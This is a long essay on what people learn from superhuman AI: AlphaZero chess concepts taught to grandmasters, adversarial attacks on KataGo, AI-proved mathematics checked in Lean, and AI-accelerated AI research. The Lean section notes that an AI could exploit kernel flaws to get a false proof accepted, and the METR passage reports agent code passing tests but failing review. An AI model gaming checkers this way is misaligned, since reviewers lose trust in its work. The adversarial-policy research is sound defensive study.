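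To find useful directions, the researchers collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in its training. For each position, AlphaZero's search produced a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. They then computed a set of weights that gave the preferred line a higher score than the inferior lines at every step. If the point of a plan was to avoid something, they looked for a lower score instead. They also kept the sum of the weights' absolute values as small as possible, which pushes most weights to zero and leaves a simpler concept.

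This gave them many candidates, most of which were of no use for teaching, so they applied two filters:

- **Is it teachable?** They found other positions that fit the concept and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
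- **Is it new?** They tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in the network's activity, using positions from AlphaZero's games and then positions from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1 percent of what was left.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters.

In one resulting puzzle, White wants a bishop on a particular square, and the grandmaster moves it there directly. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a different square, where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough that White can later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. Chess players are familiar with provoking a weakness, but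 not with doing so to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. These are the numbers of puzzles in which they found AlphaZero's move:

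| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve about one time in 16. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues report as statistically significant with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles, it should be at least 0.3 if the concepts are independent. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so it probably wasn't luck.

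What the players learned is less certain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they consider this less likely with players who already search for such moves routinely. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have settled the question. The study also tested the players on puzzles, not games, so it doesn't show that they became harder to beat. It is decent evidence that very strong players can learn something from a superhuman program in a short time, but weak evidence of how much they can learn.

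The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues) described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment can't support such a general claim, because the players saw only concepts that had passed a test of whether they could be taught. Some discarded concepts may have been useless or already familiar to the student, but others may have been too hard to learn.

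### A weakness that amateurs can understand

People have also learned to beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting their weaknesses rather than by playing better Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games, so it learned more about KataGo's weaknesses than about Go.

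The first adversary found a trick that worked well only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all. The researchers blocked the trick and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. This adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet it lost to human amateurs, who easily see that the ring is in danger.

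The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle because they give each player a single level of strength. KataGo's rating predicts its results well against ordinary opponents but very poorly against the adversary.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

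People could easily understand this weakness, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before, even though enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. A second AI found it, after training with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Fixing the weakness has been much harder than explaining it. KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. After more training, it won 47 percent of games against an updated KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses:

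- **More examples.** KataGo's developer kept adding positions from new attacks. A newly trained adversary still beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **An arms race.** The researchers trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing power, beat it in 81 percent of games at a lower search setting.
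- **A different kind of neural network.** They trained a new program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. It also lost to ring attacks.

The first two defenses made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more. But the program seems to have learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general idea. A beginner who has had the idea explained can defend against all the variations about equally well. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that practices only against itself never plays an opponent who would try this attack.

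A human partner could therefore have improved KataGo's play by watching for rings, but only against an opponent who was trying to create them. In ordinary games, the partner would have had little to add and many chances to make its play worse. The weakness also affects the research on human improvement, because studies that use such programs to score people's moves inherit any blind spots the programs have.

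### How much of the gap can learning close?

The best programs remain far ahead of people, even though human play has improved. According to Beheim, no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against the program. If studying raised that player's rating by 100 points, they would score 64 percent against their former self, a large improvement among professionals, but would still win only about one game in 900 against the program.

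Some of this gap may be knowledge that nobody has managed to teach yet. Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with what people already know, and knowledge that people don't have. They tried to teach the last two. Computing power is a different kind of obstacle, since a person may fully understand that a move works because thousands of continuations turn out well, and still be unable to check them during a game.

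One failure to learn a concept would not show that people can't learn it. The grandmasters did worse on two concepts after studying them, but with about four puzzles before and four after, this could easily be chance. A more convincing test would start with a concept that has been shown to help a student network on new positions without extra search. Strong players would study it for as long as they liked, with written explanations and the chance to try their own moves against the program. If they still did no better on new puzzles than players who had studied unrelated positions, and several teaching methods had failed, the concept would be a good candidate for knowledge that people can't acquire. The case would be stronger if no small network could learn it either, since there might be no rule simple enough for a person to remember and use.

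## Mathematics after AI began to settle major open problems

Mathematicians should find it easier than Go players do to learn from an AI that is better than they are, because a proof includes the reasoning behind its conclusion. They could test this in the autumn of 2026, when AI settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Some of its proofs, however, are far too long for anyone to read.

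### 722 papers in a day

In the summer of 2026, people still did much of the writing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an internal model found the arguments for ten sets of new results, for roughly $2,000. People turned the arguments into papers with the same model's help. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

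On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 AI-generated papers on 372 open math problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

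*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. By that count, the model completely solved about 6 percent of the problems on its full list, and it made no reported progress on nine out of ten. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

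These were open problems that people working alone had not solved, so any solution counts as augmentation, even at a rate of six percent. In most cases, people added only the problem and the prompt to the model's own work.

### What two of the results say

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many there are below any number *x*. The hypothesis limits how far off this estimate can be.

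The limit comes from the zeta function, which for an input *s* greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* and so on. The sum uses every positive whole number, but Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* how Euler rewrote it as a product with one factor for each prime, which is why the function carries information about primes. Mathematicians have extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, like the two coordinates of a point on a map. The important inputs are those where the function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, they all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that those in the strip all lie on the line down its middle, where the real part is 1/2.

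A zero far from the middle line would allow large errors in the estimate. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues explain that the estimate can then be wrong by at most about *x*^(7/8). The full Riemann hypothesis lowers this to about *x*^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. For that count, the October result allows an error of around 10^21, or one prime in 18, compared with around 10^12, or one in 18 billion, under the Riemann hypothesis.

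On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the full hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. The hard part is to show that a certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a limit across long stretches of the number line. That limit rules out zeros to the right of the middle line and, because the zeros in the strip are symmetrical about the line, to the left as well.

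The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a type of puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has *n* variables that can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. There are 2^*n* choices, so trying them all takes twice as long with each extra variable. With the best earlier algorithms, each extra variable multiplied the work by about 1.3 instead of 2.

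In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, their hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*), for some fixed number *c* greater than zero. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

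2^(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

The quantity that multiplies *n* in the exponent shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still one half when *n* is 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

The algorithm is useless for solving real puzzles. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions), far more than any computer could store. The refutation matters because researchers had proved many results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard too". Those results no longer give any reason to think the other problems are hard.

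### Who did what

| | October papers | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Riemann hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posed the question | Mathematicians, in most cases long before | Impagliazzo and Paturi, 1999 | Riemann, 1859 |
| Found the argument | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's model and, separately, Claude | Alpöge and Claude |
| Checked it | Lean, for under half of the papers | Lean, with expert review to follow | Lean and several independent checkers |
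| Explained it | The model, and experts in some cases | Researchers, within days | Mathematicians and AI, so far incompletely |

Alpöge contributed much more to his result than a prompt. He chose the problem, and by his own account he set the direction by proposing to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude then supplied many of the later steps, some in areas he did not know well. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

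One proof can't show whether Claude would have succeeded with a less expert partner or alone. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a clearer case, because Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

Mathematicians had already begun to argue about credit in September, after OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* describes a heated dispute over how much of that result was due to people.

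### How to check a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians used Lean to check human proofs before AI could produce important ones. In 2021 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked Lean's users to verify a complicated new proof (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026).

A proof in Lean spells out every step, including those a mathematician would normally skip as obvious. Each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a small program called the kernel checks this, and that Lean accepts only what the kernel has passed.

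The kernel can check each step of a proof without any information about the step's purpose. If one line states that a certain number is even, and another states that the square of every even number is even, the kernel can confirm that the square of this number is even. It can check a step that no person would have thought of in the same way. A more ingenious prover therefore doesn't require a more sophisticated checker, although a longer proof takes more time and memory to check. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent checker called nanoda checked it in 28 minutes.

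People can verify proofs from an AI that is far better at mathematics than they are, because they need to trust only the proof checker, which is small enough for them to examine.

But the checker has to be right, and AI has made that harder to assume. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Its developers published reports on two sets of flaws in August 2026. An AI that struggled to prove a theorem could in principle exploit such a flaw to get a false proof accepted. Breitner says he has not seen an agent try this unless told to.

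Lean's developers have responded by encouraging people to run several checkers written by different programmers, which are unlikely to share the same flaw. They have also added a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Claude wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent.

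People therefore rely partly on an AI-written program to check AI-written proofs. The official kernel and checkers by other programmers also accepted Alpöge's proof, so a flaw in con-leche alone could not have let an error through.

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.) Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with them.

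Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code for their checks, an agent from the same company as the system that found the proof. Rubinstein published the scripts, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. If readers had to trust Claude's report of the outcome instead, using Claude Code would be a serious weakness.

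Few people have a computer with enough memory to check a very large formal proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Relying on the company for a machine makes an outside checker less independent, even if the check is the same.

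### Does the code say what the mathematician meant?

A valid proof can prove a different statement from the one intended. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A short and natural-looking version in Lean omits the word "positive". This version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

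People would discover that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true simply because no number met both conditions. The kernel would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice the mistake.

Checking the formal statement is sometimes easy. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Szeider checked the Lean statement of OpenAI's Exponential Time refutation and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though for a slightly slower algorithm than the one in the paper.

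In other cases, stating the theorem is itself a large piece of work. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The author thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is decent evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but not against mistakes that would make it too easy to prove.

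The October papers needed this sort of reading most. Around 45 percent came with some Lean code, but for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

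Writing good definitions may therefore remain important human work for some time. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that a rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. A slightly wrong definition could do such damage if many later proofs used it, because each proof might pass the kernel while establishing something that no mathematician intended.

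### From 17 million lines to an explanation

Once people have checked the statement and the proof, they know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they may still have no idea why. McBurnett reports that after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Alpöge published only the code, without an ordinary paper. His announcement mentioned a write-up of more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, which is still too long to read in practice.

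Others began to shorten and explain the proof almost at once. On November 21, Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft guide, which grew to 265 pages by the next day. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a formal proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. It also passed all the checks. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation in conventional mathematical language.

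The explanations are still incomplete where the proof is hardest. Rubinstein's guide shows how the hypothesis follows from the limit on the weighted sum over primes, but it reduces the limit itself to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz also derives only part of the necessary estimate. Mathematicians can therefore follow the last stage of the argument but still depend on Lean for the central estimate.

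Experts made faster progress with the other results. They have worked through the October result about zeros above 7/8, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It helped that the model had written a 199-page paper and not only code.

Simpler versions of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) appeared even sooner. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that gave up some of the algorithm's speed to make the argument simpler. Computational Complexity recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's version. A month later, Cook (2026) described an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

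This is valuable work, and it began only after AI had made the discovery. People sometimes do it with AI's help, though. Rubinstein wrote the Riemann guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Sernau lists Claude as a collaborator. A person's name on a simpler proof doesn't show how much of the simplifying they did. AI also writes for beginners. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote Dunn's introduction to the zeta function at Dunn's request.

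### Is a proof without understanding worth having?

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. One of his examples was the four-color theorem, according to which four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer calculation too long to check by hand. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof arose because mathematicians also wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

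De Toffoli and Duede go further, arguing that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By this definition, Alpöge has not yet given a proof.

This is partly a disagreement about what to call the 17 million lines, but they establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which is useful by itself. Mathematicians had proved many results on the assumption that it holds, and all of these are now theorems. Researchers also know not to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis now that it has been refuted. Nobody has to understand either argument to get these benefits, so "empty triumph" seems too strong.

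De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what is missing. Mathematicians often value a proof for ideas they can use elsewhere, and they can't reuse an idea they haven't found in the code. An AI might reuse it for them, but then they would understand the next result no better than the last.

### What is left for mathematicians

Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had called for a change of priorities at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, before the autumn's results. In his lecture, which McBurnett quotes, he said that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion". By this he meant explaining, refereeing and publishing results, and finding for each one "its right proof rather than its first proof". O'Donnell, Rubinstein and others have since been doing much as he recommended.

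Tao has also described a future of "big mathematics", in which people and AI collaborate on a large scale. Willison (2026) quotes a June account in which people keep the creative parts while AI does most of the technical work. The Riemann proof fits this only partly, because Alpöge supplied an important idea at the start but credits Claude with some of the most surprising ideas later on.

Predictions about which parts of mathematics AI will leave to people have often been wrong. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October 2026 Tao said the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis five weeks later. If a mathematician of Tao's ability can be so wrong, claims that some other part of mathematics is safe from AI deserve caution.

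The most common such claim is that people will keep choosing the questions. In June, the Washington Post (2026) quoted Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying that the models lacked "broader agendas". He said he was trying to solve each problem as part of a larger program, but the models did not understand why they were working on it. In the same article, Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, suggested that mathematicians might focus more on setting directions, creating definitions, and judging which ideas are deep.

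The autumn's results are consistent with this view but are weak evidence for it. People had posed the questions that AI answered, and nobody tested how well AI would have chosen questions itself. There are also signs that people have started to share the job of choosing with AI. Leech and colleagues measured the importance of the October results partly by how many were on an AI-compiled list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. A better test would be to have AI propose new questions and definitions and see whether mathematicians who don't know their origin choose to work on them.

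Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember November 2026 as when they realized that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of human thinking. If so, people may eventually have nothing distinctive to contribute to finding new mathematics, but they could still use AI to do mathematics better than they do now. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI to translate research papers into Lean, to verify the papers and improve the research. Any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can do the same. Until recently, this kind of checking took rare expertise, and it helps a mathematician even if a stronger AI could have written the whole paper.

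Thurston thought the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it, which gives them a more secure place than this, though not necessarily a paid one. By that standard, an AI working alone achieves nothing until somebody learns from it. It can write the explanation and answer questions, but the person still has to do the learning. If the purpose were only to prove more theorems, a person might soon add nothing to what the AI can do alone.

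It is uncertain whether enough people will want to study mathematics. In the 1970s, Thurston proved one major theorem after another about foliations, a topic in geometry. By his account, most other mathematicians left the subject within a few years, and some advised students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". He believed that there was still work to do, but that the way he had published his results gave other people too little to build on. In his next field, he spent much more of his time teaching them the background.

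## AI research and the move from assistance to delegation

A mathematician can give an AI a problem and have Lean check the proof. AI researchers rarely have such a clean check. If a researcher asks an AI why a new model has stopped improving during training, someone has to judge whether the answer is right, which may take another expensive experiment. Researchers at the leading AI companies have nonetheless moved from working through tasks with an AI's help to delegating whole tasks and judging the results. They delegate to agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves, such as writing code, running it and fixing what goes wrong. One person can direct several agents at once.

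### When AI slowed people down

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced software developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. The tasks took them 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

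Augmentation was therefore negative in this trial. These developers knew their projects far better than the AI did, so they had less to gain than someone working on unfamiliar code. The trial also used AI tools from early 2025, which are long out of date. But experienced people were wrong about even the direction of the effect, which is still relevant because AI companies often ask their staff how much AI speeds them up. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said the company's staff survey deserved little weight, partly because calibrated answers are hard to get.

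METR also gave an agent a few of the trial's tasks to do alone. The *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review. Tests check whether code works in the cases their writers anticipated, while reviewers also consider whether other people can understand and maintain it.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a follow-up trial with about 40 developers. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new data suggested that newer models were speeding developers up, but the method had become unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do unaided. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial would have underestimated the gain.

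Timing one task at a time also leaves out the main benefit of delegation. An agent that takes five hours on a task that a person could do in three can still save that person time if they spend only half an hour on it and do something else while the agent runs.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. In August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October, the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These figures measure how much the agents run, and they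 can rise just because researchers switch to a more expensive model.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also estimates how often the agents succeed. In October they completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

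The rise in the success rate may not come entirely from better agents, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. Learning which tasks agents do well would raise the rate even if the agents had not improved, while delegating harder tasks would make the rate understate how much they had improved.

A simple example shows how much time such success rates could save a researcher. Suppose a task would take the researcher three hours. Briefing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task from scratch. At a success rate of 23 percent, delegating takes 2 hours 49 minutes of the researcher's time on average, which hardly seems worthwhile. At 46 percent it takes 2 hours 7 minutes, and at 79 percent 1 hour 8 minutes. In practice, a failed attempt often leaves some useful work behind, or the agent needs only a hint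 to succeed. In the six months to July, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR has tried to measure whether this activity produces better models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

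Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

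It is harder to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Acceleration alone is not evidence that AI caused it. One of the largest jumps came with the model Claude Mythos Preview, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people involved.

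Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, but by its own account, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that it also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped show how much the remaining human work is slowing research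 down.

### The part that stays at human speed

Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours, of which 90 go on work that AI can take over and 10 on work that the person keeps. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. In general, if *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *k* is the factor by which AI speeds it up,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

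Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. With *p* = 0.9, it gives:

| *k* | Hours for AI's part | Hours for the person's part | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 10 | 9.9 |

The speed-up never exceeds 10, however fast the AI becomes, because the person still needs 10 hours. When *k* is 100, those hours make up 92 percent of the total time. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. Giving the AI nine of the person's ten hours of work instead would raise it to 50.

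Human attention limits how many projects a person can finish, even when that person directs many agents at once. Someone who must spend 10 hours on each project can finish at most one every 10 hours, whether there are ten agents or ten thousand. That limit holds until the person delegates some of those 10 hours of work to the agents.

OpenAI expects this to happen in its own research. It predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may also hold research back more as other bottlenecks diminish. Agents have already replaced some human help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell as agents became good at helping with these, and one team has stopped holding them.

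The formula also helps interpret a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If half of their work had originally been something other than coding, the speed-up could be at most 2, and they could write eight times as much code only by writing more of it for each result. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used several models to estimate what the increase in code implies for research. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found a speed-up of more than 2 from coding agents alone with every model he tried, though some of his colleagues disagree. However, a commenter on Kwa's post reports that agents let a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

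Cotra worked backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much faster the researchers themselves must be. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If both used to contribute equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
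2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises only with the square root of labor. Going two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. But developers in METR's trial got this sort of estimate very wrong. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, a much lower speed-up of about 1.7 times per person. Both figures are based on staff judgments rather than measurements, and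 they come from different companies.

By the bottleneck formula, research can speed up tenfold only if the work that people still do at their old speed used to take up no more than a tenth of their time. That would be surprising if Anthropic's researchers have to step in as often as OpenAI's did on long tasks. Cotra's square-root model has no such ceiling, because enough labor can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In the subtitle, Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year". That extrapolation requires people to keep handing over more of their remaining work, or AI to find ways around it. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which suggests that this is possible, but the supporting analysis is among the redacted material.

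### What people still do

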